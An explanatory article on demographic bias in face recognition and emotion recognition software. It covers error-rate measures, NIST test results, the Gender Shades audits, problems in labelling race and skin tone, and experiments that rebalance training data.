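# Bias in Face and Emotion Recognition Systems and Whether It Can Be Programmed Out

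## What does it mean for software that judges faces to be biased?

Face analysis software takes a picture of a face and produces an answer about it. Phones use it to unlock for their owners, border agencies use it to check travellers, and police forces use it to search collections of old photographs for suspects. Some companies sell versions that name the mood a face seems to show. People who call this software biased usually mean that it makes more mistakes about some races, sexes or age groups than others. The word has other meanings too, and much of the public argument comes from confusing those meanings or the different kinds of software.

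### Recognition, classification and emotion

Face recognition establishes who someone is. In face verification (1:1), the software checks whether two photographs show the same person, as a phone does when it compares the face in front of it with its owner's stored image. In face identification (1:N), it searches a database of N reference images for a match to one photograph, called the probe image.

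Face classification sorts a single face into a category, such as male or female. Emotion recognition is a kind of classification that assigns a face a label such as "angry". A passport office has a record of a person's sex, but nobody has a comparable record of what the person felt when a photo was taken, so the "right" answer for emotion is often an onlooker's opinion.

An error figure for one task can't simply be carried over to another. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known study in the field, tested three commercial products that guess a person's sex from one photograph and found that they did worst on darker-skinned women. Newspapers and campaigners cited it as proof that face recognition was biased. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), objected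 that the study had not tested recognition. A classifier assigns one face to built-in categories, whereas a recognition system compares two faces and has no built-in information about any particular person. The report still treated the study as a cautionary tale, because it showed that group membership can have a sizeable effect on software that processes faces and that developers' products differ a lot.

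### From photograph to decision

In face recognition, a camera takes a picture, a detector finds the face in it, and the software crops and straightens the face. A neural network (a program with a very large number of adjustable settings) then turns the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the face. *UFPR-PEs* (Diano, Biesseck and colleagues, 2026) used videos of Brazilian politicians to test a system that converts a crop of 112 by 112 pixels into 512 numbers.

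To compare two faces, the software compares their embeddings. One common method treats each embedding as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions and takes the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

similarity = (e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖)

The result, called the similarity score, is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the Brazilian data, frames that scored 0.60 or more against the same politician's official portrait were mostly clear frontal views. Frames that scored 0.30 or below tended to be of poor quality or to show the face in profile or heavily covered.

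To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold, and the system declares a match when the score reaches it. Developers choose their own scales. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, some products score from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000. None of these scores is a probability, so a score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that the two photographs show the same person.

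No programmer decides what the 512 numbers stand for. The developer gathers a large collection of photographs labelled by identity, and a training procedure adjusts the network's settings until pictures of the same person give similar embeddings and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. The finished network is then used on people who were never in the collection. If it separates two elderly women less well than two young men, the difference results from the examples and what the training rewarded, so there is no rule in the code for an engineer to find and delete. Engineers usually learn of the problem only by counting errors for each group.

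### The four error rates

The two recognition tasks have separate error measures, because comparing one pair of photographs is a different event from searching a whole database.

| Rate | What it counts | Who typically bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR), 1:1 | Share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly declares a match | The system's owner, or the person whose phone or account an impostor opens |
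| False non-match rate (FNMR), 1:1 | Share of comparisons of the same person that the system wrongly rejects | The legitimate user, locked out or delayed |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR), 1:N | Share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return someone above the threshold | A stranger who becomes a suspect |
| True positive identification rate (TPIR), 1:N | Share of searches for people who are in the database that return the right person | When it is low, the investigator who misses a lead |

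To measure the FMR, a tester runs many pairs of photographs of different people through the software and divides the number of scores at or above the threshold by the number of pairs. To measure the FNMR, the tester uses pairs of photographs of the same person and finds the share that score below the threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and the FPIR but raises the FNMR and lowers the TPIR. An error rate therefore means little without its threshold, and so does a claim that a system is "99% accurate" if it doesn't specify which error was counted.

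Most systems apply one threshold to everybody because they usually cannot adjust it to the person in the picture. Suppose that pairs of strangers from one group tend to score a little higher than pairs of strangers from another. Drozdowski, Rathgeb and colleagues (2020), in *Demographic Bias in Biometrics*, call this differential performance, following earlier work by Howard and colleagues. It becomes a differential outcome, meaning a gap in error rates, when some of those pairs cross the threshold. The international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC 19795-10, accordingly recommends one global threshold with the FMR and FNMR reported for each group. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) follows that advice and warns against researchers' habit of picking the best threshold for each group separately, which makes a system look fairer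 than it would be in use.

The last column of the table uses the word "typically" because the harm from an error depends on how the system is used. Someone who applies for a visa under a false name gains when the search misses them. A casino that mistakes a visitor for a known high-roller may offer them free hospitality. At an aircraft gate, nearly everyone is entitled to board, so the common error is a false rejection, which staff can correct by checking a paper list. At a football stadium with a watchlist, tens of thousands of people walk past the camera and almost none of them are on the list, so the common error is a false positive, which harms bystanders.

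Police investigations often use no threshold. The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, say 50, whether or not the person is in the database, so the FPIR is 100% by design. Grother and colleagues conclude that differences between groups in the software's false positive rate then don't matter, and that the human reviewer's accuracy in judging the candidates does. They are right about the rate, since every search produces a list, but the software still determines whose faces are on that list.

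### Why tiny rates matter in large searches

Differences in false match rates between groups can matter even when the rates are very small, because a database search makes many comparisons, and each could produce a false match. NIST recalls that one reaction to the 2019 report was "so what?", because the rates were so small that the differences seemed unimportant in practice.

Take a system with an FMR of 1 in a million and a database of 100,000 photographs. The search comes out clean for someone who is not in the database only if all 100,000 comparisons do. So, if the comparisons are independent,

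FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

which here is 1 − 0.999999^100,000, or about 9.5%. As long as the product is small, N × FMR gives nearly the same answer (10%) with less effort. Now take a second group whose FMR is ten times lower, 1 in 10 million. Its members get a false candidate in about 1% of searches. Run 10,000 searches for people from each group who are not in the database, and the first group gets roughly 950 false alarms and the second roughly 100. Both false match rates would have looked negligible on a specification sheet.

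With a million photographs and the same threshold, the false positive rate per search becomes 63% for the first group and 9.5% for the second. The ratio has shrunk because a search that returns several wrong faces still counts as only one false positive, but the system is now close to useless for the first group. An operator would normally raise the threshold as the database grew, which would cause the system to miss more true matches.

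False matches occur mostly between people in the same demographic group, whereas this simple version assumes that a person is equally likely to match anyone in the database. When NIST sorted people by sex and region of birth, false positives were perhaps 10 to 100 times rarer across groups than within them, so a person's chance of a false match depends on who is in the database. In NIST's toy example, the database has 20,000 women and 80,000 men, the FMR is 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men, and there are no false matches between the sexes. Among people who are not in the database, a woman then has about an 18% chance of a false match, more than twenty times a man's 0.8%, even though women make up only a fifth of the database.

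The formula also fails for some products. Some developers rescale each score according to the rest of the database, and others replace the N comparisons with a faster search structure. For some of these systems, the FPIR stays roughly flat as the database grows. A buyer can't infer how these systems behave from 1:1 results and has to test the search itself.

### Three things people call bias

NIST calls a gap in error rates between groups a "demographic differential". It prefers this term to "bias", which has different meanings in statistics, sociology and electrical engineering. Each differential is specific to an algorithm, a threshold and a set of photographs. There is a separate dispute, with its own mathematics, over which error rates must be equal for a system to count as fair.

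Many people who complain of bias mean, more broadly, that some groups end up worse treated. The number of false positives a group suffers depends on how often the software falsely matches its members, how often somebody searches for them, and how many of them are in the database. Only the first of these is a property of the software. If two groups of equal size both have an FPIR of 1%, and police run 3,000 searches on innocent members of one and 1,000 on innocent members of the other, an algorithm with no differential will produce 30 false leads for the first group and 10 for the second. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation across 100 US police departments, by Garvie and colleagues, which found that African Americans were more likely than others to be stopped and subjected to face recognition searches. Conversely, a differential in the software may do little harm, as when a higher FNMR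 on a phone means only that its owner has to try a second time.

To a statistician, bias may instead mean that a sample does not resemble the population it represents. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled two collections of photographs then used as tests and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one (IJB-A) and 86.2% of the other (Adience). Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of Adience. A skewed test can hide a high error rate for an underrepresented group. If a product were wrong about 1% of lighter faces and 10% of darker ones, its overall error on a collection with Adience's mix would be only 2.2%. Skew in the photographs used for training can help cause the unequal errors in the first place. However, a skewed collection does not always lead to unequal errors, and they can still occur with a balanced one.

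### Sorting people into groups

Whichever meaning is at issue, a researcher has to decide who belongs to which group, and the photographs don't settle it.

Government testers rely on whatever demographic information the files contain. Grother and colleagues had race entries for US police mugshots, but only country of birth for their visa, immigration and border photographs. They used country of birth as a proxy for race and kept to countries with little long-distance immigration. The proxy is reasonable for Poland or Nigeria but poor for France or the United States, which NIST therefore leaves out of its current tests. Country of birth also groups Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo Nigerians together.

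Academic collections more often have annotators look at a face and pick a race. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) tested how well such labels agree across collections. They took four collections that all sort faces into Black, white, Asian and Indian, trained a classifier on each, and had all four label the same faces. The classifier trained on the BFW collection reproduced BFW's own labels 90% of the time, but those of the FairFace collection only 64% of the time. Khan and Fu then gathered faces from particular ethnic groups. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between the classifiers was 0.96 for Koreans and 0.94 for Icelanders, but 0.47 for Filipinos and 0.35 for the Baloch of western South Asia. Each sample had only 27 to 49 faces, but the pattern supports their reading that the categories fit people who look like the stereotype and are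 applied inconsistently to others. A developer who closes the gap for "Asian" faces in one collection may not have closed it in the next, and may not have narrowed it for Filipinos in either.

Asking people to state their own race avoids the guessing. Diano and colleagues used the race or colour that Brazilian politicians had declared in official election records. One option is *parda*, which 45.3% of Brazilians chose in the 2022 census and which has no direct equivalent in American or European schemes. But the researchers concede that Brazil's race-linked electoral quotas and public campaign funding may influence what a candidate declares.

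Skin tone seems more objective than race, but it is also hard to label consistently. Buolamwini and Gebru preferred it because racial categories shift between countries and over time, and people within one category vary widely in appearance. They used the six-type Fitzpatrick scale and had a dermatologist settle the labels. But dermatologists devised that scale to judge how skin reacts to the sun, and it has little range at the dark end, so *AI-Face* (2024) used the newer ten-tone Monk scale instead. Finer scales are harder to apply. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), annotators with a ten-page protocol agreed on the exact Monk tone only 38.8% of the time, though they came within one tone 88% of the time.

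Photographs can also distort measurements of skin tone. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021) compared readings from a colour meter with lightness computed from pictures. The meter gave distinct peaks for volunteers who identified as Black and as white, while the values from pictures overlapped heavily. Skin tone is also only one of the ways faces differ. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* links some false negatives to the underexposure of dark skin, but attributes false positives mainly to similar anatomy, which a skin-tone label does not record. In emotion recognition research, *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) also uses skin tone as an admittedly imperfect proxy for race, on the grounds that nobody can reliably determine race from an image.

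Sex gets the least scrutiny of the three. Drozdowski and colleagues observe that studies commonly treat it as binary and use "sex" and "gender" interchangeably. Buolamwini and Gebru assigned it from names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance, and acknowledged that the male and female labels of the products they tested leave out transgender people. Official records can be inconsistent too. In NIST's database of about 350,000 people, about 0.2% have photographs with conflicting entries for sex, which could reflect a typing error or a change in what the person reported. If labeling mistakes are random, they mix the groups together and make a gap in error rates look smaller than it is.

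## How unequal are the errors of face recognition systems now?

The best face recognition systems now miss very few people in good photographs, but their false match rates still differ greatly between demographic groups. At a single threshold, most of the leading products confuse elderly West African women with one another far more often than they confuse people in other groups. People have argued since 2019 over how much this matters, and both sides cite the same test results.

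### *Gender Shades* and its re-audit

The figures that made the subject famous came from sex classifiers, not recognition systems. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, a set roughly balanced by sex and skin type. They used it to test products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. None of the three misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but the worst misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, where random guessing would misclassify about 50%.

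Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the test again. Within seven months of the original study, all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The new audit also covered Amazon and Kairos, which the original had left out. Amazon's classifier misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%, compared with overall error rates of 8.66% and 6.60%.

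The contrast suggests that public embarrassment prompts companies to improve their products, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. The original study had not tested Amazon or Kairos, so nobody can tell whether they had been improving too. The three named companies also knew by then what sort of portraits the test used, and their products may have improved less on other photographs.

### NIST's test of 189 algorithms

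In December 2019 Grother and colleagues published a test of face recognition itself. They ran 189 algorithms, submitted to NIST by 99 developers, on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. Most of the algorithms were commercial, though not all were finished products. The images came from four US government collections: mugshots, visa photographs, photographs from applications for immigration benefits, and pictures taken at border crossings. Only the border pictures often fell short of official standards for image quality.

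Developers score faces on incompatible scales, so the testers set a separate threshold for each algorithm. According to Privacy SOS, a website of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, they found the threshold that gave a chosen false match rate for white men, such as one in 10,000 comparisons, and then applied it to everybody else.

False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. On the application photographs, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. On the mugshots, they were highest for American Indians and also raised for African Americans and Asians. Women had more false positives than men with nearly every algorithm, though the difference was smaller than between races. Children and the elderly had more false positives than middle-aged adults.

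False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than 3, and which groups had the highest rates depended on the type of photograph. Black and white Americans had the lowest rates on the mugshots, which police take with equipment set up to photograph all races well. On the border pictures, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest rates. Most earlier studies had reported only false negatives, so they missed the larger gap in false positives.

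Several algorithms from China were exceptions, with low false positive rates on East Asian faces. NIST took this as a hint, though not proof, that training data matters. In searches of 1.6 million mugshots, African American women had the highest false positive rates with many algorithms, but a few highly accurate ones had no detectable gap in false positives.

NIST published a draft follow-up in 2022. According to *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, from the trade site Biometric Update, developers had narrowed the gaps by then, but it was difficult to measure by how much.

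### The current table for face verification

NIST still runs the test. By March 2026 developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms to the verification track, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

To build the demographic table, NIST fixes one threshold for each algorithm so that its overall FMR is 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. The testers divide people into 50 groups, using five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes, and compare good frontal portraits of different people within each group. This is a hard test because the software is most likely to confuse people of the same sex, age and origin. For each algorithm, the table lists the lowest and highest group FMRs and the ratio between them.

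*A Critical Choice*, published by the American developer Paravision, reproduces the worst-group rates for the 25 developers' algorithms that missed the fewest genuine matches as of June 2024. Nine of them are listed below, from the lowest worst-group rate to the highest.

| Algorithm | FMR in its worst group | About 1 in | Multiple of the overall FMR | Worst group | Overall FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
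| Paravision 013 | 0.00086 | 1,160 | 29 | Eastern European males, 12–20 | 0.19% |
| Toshiba 008 | 0.00439 | 228 | 146 | West African women over 65 | 0.17% |
| CloudWalk 007 | 0.00710 | 141 | 237 | West African women over 65 | 0.15% |
| ROC 016 | 0.00831 | 120 | 277 | West African women over 65 | 0.18% |
| Clearview AI 001 | 0.00845 | 118 | 282 | West African women over 65 | 0.19% |
| Idemia 010 | 0.01449 | 69 | 483 | West African women over 65 | 0.17% |
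| SenseTime 008 | 0.01709 | 59 | 570 | West African women over 65 | 0.17% |
| Recognito 001 | 0.01878 | 53 | 626 | West African women over 65 | 0.13% |
| Intema 001 | 0.02071 | 48 | 690 | West African women over 65 | 0.15% |

Paravision has an interest in this comparison and chose the measure on which it ranks first, but the data come from NIST. They reflect poorly on the whole industry, since 24 of the 25 algorithms have their highest FMR for the same group, West African women over 65. A buyer who compared only missed matches would see little difference between the products, but their worst-group FMRs differ by up to a factor of 24.

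The usual measure of accuracy also doesn't help a buyer find the products with the smallest problem. Recognito's algorithm misses the fewest genuine matches of all 25 but has the third-highest worst-group FMR. Paravision's has the lowest worst-group FMR but ties for the most misses. In 2019, when the field included many poor algorithms, the more accurate ones tended to have smaller gaps, but that pattern seems to be of little use for choosing among the leading algorithms.

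NIST's own staff give similar figures. In *Face Recognition*, a talk to computer scientists in June 2026, Grother (2026) gave results for an algorithm that the Slovak company Innovatrics had submitted in 2023. At a single threshold, its FMR was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 and under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. The highest rate is more than 200 times the lowest. At these rates, a 70-year-old Nigerian woman using the passport of a randomly chosen Nigerian woman of about her age would pass a face check about once in 72 attempts. A young Polish man using a randomly chosen young Polish man's passport would pass about once in 16,000.

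Missed matches have become much rarer. In his talk, Grother showed two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while two from 2024 and 2025 matched them with very high scores. The remaining failures come mostly from very poor pictures, long gaps between photographs, children's changing faces and injuries. Bad lighting or a badly aimed camera can still cause more missed matches for one group than for others.

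Researchers outside NIST have also found gaps, though smaller ones. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (November 2026) tested several systems on FairFace, a public collection of faces sorted into seven racial groups. With one system, the FMR for Indian faces was 2.5 times the median group's and the FMR for white faces was 0.3 times the median, a ratio of 8.7 between the highest and lowest groups. Black faces were at the median. Seven openly available systems had lower ratios, from 2.8 to 3.6.

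These figures are compatible with NIST's. A comparison of seven racial groups averages over age and sex, so elderly women are counted in a much larger group, whereas NIST's table shows the worst of 50 narrow groups. FairFace's racial labels are also among those that are hard for classifiers to reproduce, and mislabelled faces make groups look more alike. The ratio also depends on small decisions by the researchers, and rose from 8.7 to 15.7 with a different cut-off for setting aside suspected duplicate photographs.

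### Gaps in database searches

NIST keeps a separate table for face identification (1:N), with a guide that it updated in December 2025. The testers use 858,098 photographs of 654,431 people to search a database of about 350,000 people. They divide the people they search for into eight groups, by sex and four regions of birth. Grother explains that they set each algorithm's threshold so that about 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the database return a false candidate, then apply the same threshold to every other group.

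In one result cited in NIST's guide, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for East Asian women is about 200 times that for Eastern European women. That works out at about two in five searches for an East Asian woman who isn't in the database returning a stranger. In another result, the rate for West African women is about 19 times that for Eastern European women. The guide also cites an algorithm with which no group's rate is more than three times that for Eastern European women.

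These ratios depend on who is in the database as well as on the software. It holds 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and only 10,675 West African women, and false matches occur mostly within a group. A rough correction is possible by running the formula that links FPIR to FMR backwards, with each group's own numbers in the database as N. That gives the gap for a single comparison:

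- For East Asian women, the 200-fold gap per search shrinks to about 75-fold per comparison.
- For West African women, the 19-fold gap grows to about 50-fold.

The calculation ignores matches between groups and assumes that the software makes N separate comparisons. Still, it suggests that West African women do fairly well in NIST's table partly because so few of them are in the database. The same algorithm could do considerably worse on them in a database that held more of them. An agency that wants to know its error rates has to test its own system at its own settings, as Britain's National Physical Laboratory has done for police forces.

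### "Undetectable" differences and hundredfold ratios

Soon after the 2019 report, the technology's makers and their critics gave opposite accounts of it. *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, from the Security Industry Association, the industry's American trade body, said that the most accurate technologies had "undetectable" differences between groups. It counted six suppliers of such algorithms, including those that served the FBI and US Customs and Border Protection. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the Washington think tank ITIF, made the same point. Privacy SOS stressed instead that most of the algorithms did worse on Black, Asian and Native American faces.

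Both statements are true, but "undetectable" applies more narrowly than the industry's summary implies. Grother and colleagues used the word for false positives in database searches, and only for some developers' algorithms. Software that searches a database can adjust its scores using the other faces in it, but software that compares two photographs can't. The trade body is right that such algorithms count against the idea that bias is inherent in the technology. But they don't help someone whose face is run through a different product, and an agency usually uses only one.

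The association also questioned some of the largest ratios. One of the most accurate verification algorithms had an FMR of about 1% for people born in Somalia and 0.07% for people born in neighbouring Ethiopia, whose main ethnic groups the association considers closely related to Somalis. It suspected errors in the records or differences in how officials took the pictures. That is plausible, since if a database lists one person under two identities, correctly matching that person's pictures across them counts as a false match. But the wider pattern doesn't depend on the Somali figures, as the recent figures for Kenyan and Nigerian women show.

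The association's main argument was that large ratios between groups can come from tiny error rates. One algorithm in the mugshot test had an FMR of 0.01% for white men, 0.025% for Black men and 0.1% for Black women. It falsely matched Black women ten times as often as white men, but was still right about 99.9% of pairs of different Black women. The association also noted that only four of the 116 algorithms in that test had an FMR above 1% for any race or sex.

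A ratio can also mislead someone choosing between products. Suppose algorithm A has an FMR of 1 in a million for its best-served group and 1 in 10,000 for its worst, while algorithm B has 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. A's ratio is 100 and B's is 10, but B's worst-served group gets 100 times as many false matches as A's. Paravision's algorithm made no false matches in its best-served group, so its ratio is infinite, even though its worst-group rate is the lowest of the 25.

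*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of face verification by AI models that handle both text and images, therefore also uses a steadier measure. It divides the highest rate by the geometric mean of all K groups' rates:

R = highest FMR / lowest FMR

M = highest FMR / (FMR₁ × FMR₂ × … × FMR_K)^(1/K)

If four groups have error rates of 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.001, R is 100 and M is 10. If the developer then cuts the best-served group's rate a hundredfold and leaves the others unchanged, R rises to 10,000 and M to about 32. M is less sensitive to one very low rate, but neither measure can be calculated when a rate is exactly zero unless the tester substitutes a small number. Both measures also get worse in this example although nobody is worse off, so anyone comparing products needs the worst-group rate alongside either one.

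Small error rates add up over many comparisons, but the association argued that many databases are small, giving the example of the 250 passengers on a flight. Even with 250 comparisons, a false match rate of 0.1% would give a Black woman who was not on the list a 22% chance of a false match if all the passengers were Black women. A white man compared with 250 white men would have a 2.5% chance. An airline would presumably want a much stricter threshold, but if it based that threshold on the average passenger's error rate, the worst-served group could still have more false matches than the airline meant to allow.

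## How does bias get into face recognition?

False matches and missed matches mostly have different causes. Missed matches depend heavily on the photograph, since a dark or badly angled picture gets a low similarity score even when it shows the right person. False matches happen even with excellent photographs, and NIST lists a shortage of training examples from some groups as one possible reason their rates differ between groups. Several research teams have trained the same network on different mixes of people, and equal numbers from each group have rarely led to equal errors. This is evidence against the common claim that unbalanced training data explains the whole problem.

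### Why strangers in some groups get higher scores

Many recognition networks learn by sorting photographs by person. The network keeps one reference direction in the embedding space for each person in the training collection, and training moves each photograph's embedding towards its own person's direction and away from everybody else's. ArcFace, a widely used method, also demands a safety margin m. The angle between the photograph and the right person has to be smaller than the angle to any other person by at least that margin:

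θ_own + m < θ_other

The finished network is good at separating people by the features that distinguished its training subjects. Suppose a collection has 10,000 white men and 100 West African women. Among n people there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the network has to separate about 50 million pairs of white men but only 4,950 pairs of West African women. It can separate each woman from nearly everyone else in the collection by placing all the women in one small region, and training does little to spread them out within it. West African women who were not in the collection will probably be placed there too and get high similarity scores with one another.

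A little crowding can produce a large gap in false matches between groups. Suppose the similarity scores for pairs of strangers in one group follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the threshold for a match is 0.4. About 1 pair in 32,000 reaches the threshold. In a group with the same spread but an average of 0.05, about 1 pair in 4,300 does. If the average is 0.1, about 1 in 740 does, which is 43 times the first group's rate. Real scores don't follow a perfect bell curve, but they also thin out quickly towards the high end, so a small shift can multiply the false match rate (FMR).

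Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, found this kind of crowding among women. They used MORPH, a research collection of mugshot-style photographs from US public records, and a set of Asian celebrity photographs from the web. They took one embedding per person, merged the closest ones into clusters, and measured how quickly the number of clusters fell as they raised the distance allowed for merging. Women's embeddings merged at shorter distances than men's. The difference was large for Black Americans, smaller for white Americans and close to zero for the Asian celebrities, and the gaps in false match rate between the sexes followed the same order.

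The researchers' experiment can't establish their conclusion that women's faces are inherently more alike than men's, because the network produced the distances. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review of work at the Florida Institute of Technology and the University of Notre Dame, reports direct measurements of faces, taken from three-dimensional scans of 583 women and 480 men. Men's faces varied more in height, which might make them easier to tell apart. Removing the longest and shortest male faces made the variation nearly equal, but pairs of different women still had higher similarity scores than pairs of different men. Matching the sexes on the ratio of face width to height made no visible difference either. These measurements are crude, so subtler similarities among women's faces could still play a part.

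### Changing the mix of men and women

If a shortage of women in the training data causes the gap between the sexes, training on equal numbers of men and women should close it. Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, trained the same type of network 42 times, using two collections of web photographs, three training objectives and seven mixes of men and women. The table gives the false non-match rate (FNMR) on MORPH photographs for their most accurate combination, with the FMR held at 1 in 100,000. They trained the network in each row on about 1.9 million photographs of about 22,500 people.

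| Women's share of training data | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.09% | 2.29% | 5.21% | 1.65% |
| 75% | 1.41% | 2.43% | 0.57% | 1.15% |
| 50% | 0.76% | 2.55% | 0.28% | 1.56% |
| 25% | 0.79% | 3.49% | 0.22% | 1.42% |
| 0% | 0.50% | 5.06% | 0.19% | 2.12% |

The gender mix of the training data affects accuracy. Men do badly with a network trained only on women, and women do worst with one trained only on men. But an equal split still leaves women with several times as many missed matches as men. The gap is smallest when women make up 75% of the training data. (The paper's abstract states the opposite, but its tables and conclusion both support 75%.) For white faces, the gap narrows mostly because men do worse. Going from 50% to 75% women raises white men's rate of missed matches by 0.65 percentage points and lowers white women's by only 0.12.

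Across all the objectives, collections and test sets, networks trained on the larger balanced collections did better on men than on women in 22 of 24 comparisons.

Balancing a collection by deleting photographs can hurt the group it is meant to help. The better collection had 59,563 men and 22,499 women, and a network trained on all of it had an FNMR of 0.61% for white women. When the researchers removed men from the collection until the numbers were equal, the rate rose to 0.91%, so the extra photographs of men had evidently helped the network recognize women. When they halved the balanced collection, the rate rose to 2.55%, though the smaller collection also got a shorter training run. The total amount of data therefore seems to have mattered more to women's results than women's share of it. With an older and less accurate training objective, however, removing men did improve women's results.

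### Changing the racial mix

Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues ran a similar experiment on race for *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021). Their training photographs came from BUPT-Balancedface, a collection with 7,000 people under each of four labels (African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian). They tested the networks on Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), a benchmark with 6,000 deliberately difficult pairs of photographs for each label. For the main experiment, they assembled 89 training sets, each with 5,000 people and 18 photographs per person, and varied only the racial mix.

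| Training mix | African | Asian | White | Indian | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% from each group | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 13.5 |
| 30% African, 23.3% from each other group | 73.0% | 71.8% | 79.3% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 8.2 |

The variance is the average squared distance of the four accuracies from their mean, so a lower variance means more equal results. A modest surplus of African faces made the results more equal without lowering the average accuracy.

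That is weaker evidence for a 30% share than it looks. A training set with 28% African faces had a variance of 12.2, although it differed from the 30% set by only about 84 people. Training results vary by chance, and the researchers give only one for each mix. When they repeated the training in a separate experiment, accuracies typically varied by a few tenths of a point. Random swings of half a point in each accuracy could move the variance by nearly 2. With 88 unequal mixes to choose from, some were also bound to beat the equal one by luck.

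The networks were most accurate on white faces in all 45 of the training mixes closest to an equal split. The lowest variance in the experiment came from a mix of 25% African and 75% Asian faces, with no white or Indian faces. Few developers would want to use that mix, because networks trained only on Asian faces were the least accurate of those trained on a single group.

Training one of those single-group networks on a group's own faces also did not always give that group the best accuracy. An ArcFace network trained only on Asian faces got 71.8% of the Asian test pairs right, compared with 76.4% for one trained only on white faces and 75.0% for one trained only on African faces. The latter two networks also did better on Indian faces than one trained on Indian faces.

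Training on a larger balanced collection doesn't remove the gap either. In *Towards Fair Face Verification*, Sarridis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2023) trained an ArcFace network on faces of 28,000 celebrities, roughly balanced by skin tone. With false positives held at 1%, it recognised 91.35% of same-person pairs of white faces but only 80.10% of African ones. Among Asian faces, the figures were 86.21% for men and 74.49% for women. The gap looks smaller in overall accuracy, which was 95.9% for white faces and 92.4% for African ones.

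### Why equal headcounts don't give equal errors

A headcount alone doesn't show how useful a collection is for training, because people differ in how many photographs they have, how those photographs look and how much the network can learn from them.

To test the value of extra photographs, Gwilliam and colleagues started with 2,500 people from each group and 10 photographs of each person. They then added 12,500 photographs to one group, either as five more of each existing person or as 10 each of 1,250 new people. Adding photographs of existing people raised accuracy much more than adding new people did, in all but one combination of training and test groups. Two groups with the same number of people can therefore contribute very different amounts of useful data.

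The researchers also found that the Asian and Indian faces in the training collection tended to fill more of the picture than the faces in the test photographs, while the African and white faces matched the test photographs better. This could partly explain why training on Asian or Indian faces worked so poorly.

The ethnicity labels in training data are another weakness. Neto, Damer and colleagues argue in *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) that developers should treat ethnicity as a matter of degree. They trained a classifier to estimate the probability that each photograph belonged to each of the four groups, and used these probabilities to measure how typical each person was of their label. They then removed half of the 7,000 African people from the BUPT-Balancedface dataset and trained a network on the rest. Accuracy on African faces was 92.8% when they kept the 3,500 most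 typical people, just under 90% when they kept the 3,500 least typical, and 93.4% when they kept all 7,000.

Two training sets with the same number of people differed by nearly three points. But for Asian and white faces, the choice of which half to keep made almost no difference, so typicality can't be a general explanation.

Neto and colleagues then balanced the groups by typicality instead of number. Their method repeatedly removes the least typical person from whichever group has the lowest average typicality score. One version, which also favours keeping people with many photographs, removed 3,500 of the 28,000 people. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.0% on African faces and fell from 96.7% to 96.2% on white faces, which narrowed the gap from 3.3 points to 2.2 and left the average at 94.8%.

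Removing half of the collection with a simpler version of the method brought all four groups within 1.3 points of one another, but every group did worse than with the full collection. Results fell by 4.7 points for White faces and 2.4 for African faces. Much of that equality comes from levelling down, or making results worse for the better-served group.

Another drawback of the typicality score is that it measures only how confidently a classifier assigns a face to one of four labels. The same researchers labelled the training collection and created the benchmark. Khan and Fu's comparison of racial labels suggested that such categories fit people who look like the stereotype. Removing the least typical faces could therefore improve a group's average while making the system worse for members who don't fit the stereotype, and a test with only four labels would not reveal this.

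Developers could also change the mix of training faces by adding synthetic ones, in principle generating as many people from each group as they need. In a project described by Neto and colleagues, Yucer and colleagues selected 1,200 real people balanced by race and used an image generator to make versions of each person with the features of other races. This improved fairness, but overall performance fell. Image generators also learn from real photographs, so they may be worst at producing varied faces for the groups that most need them.

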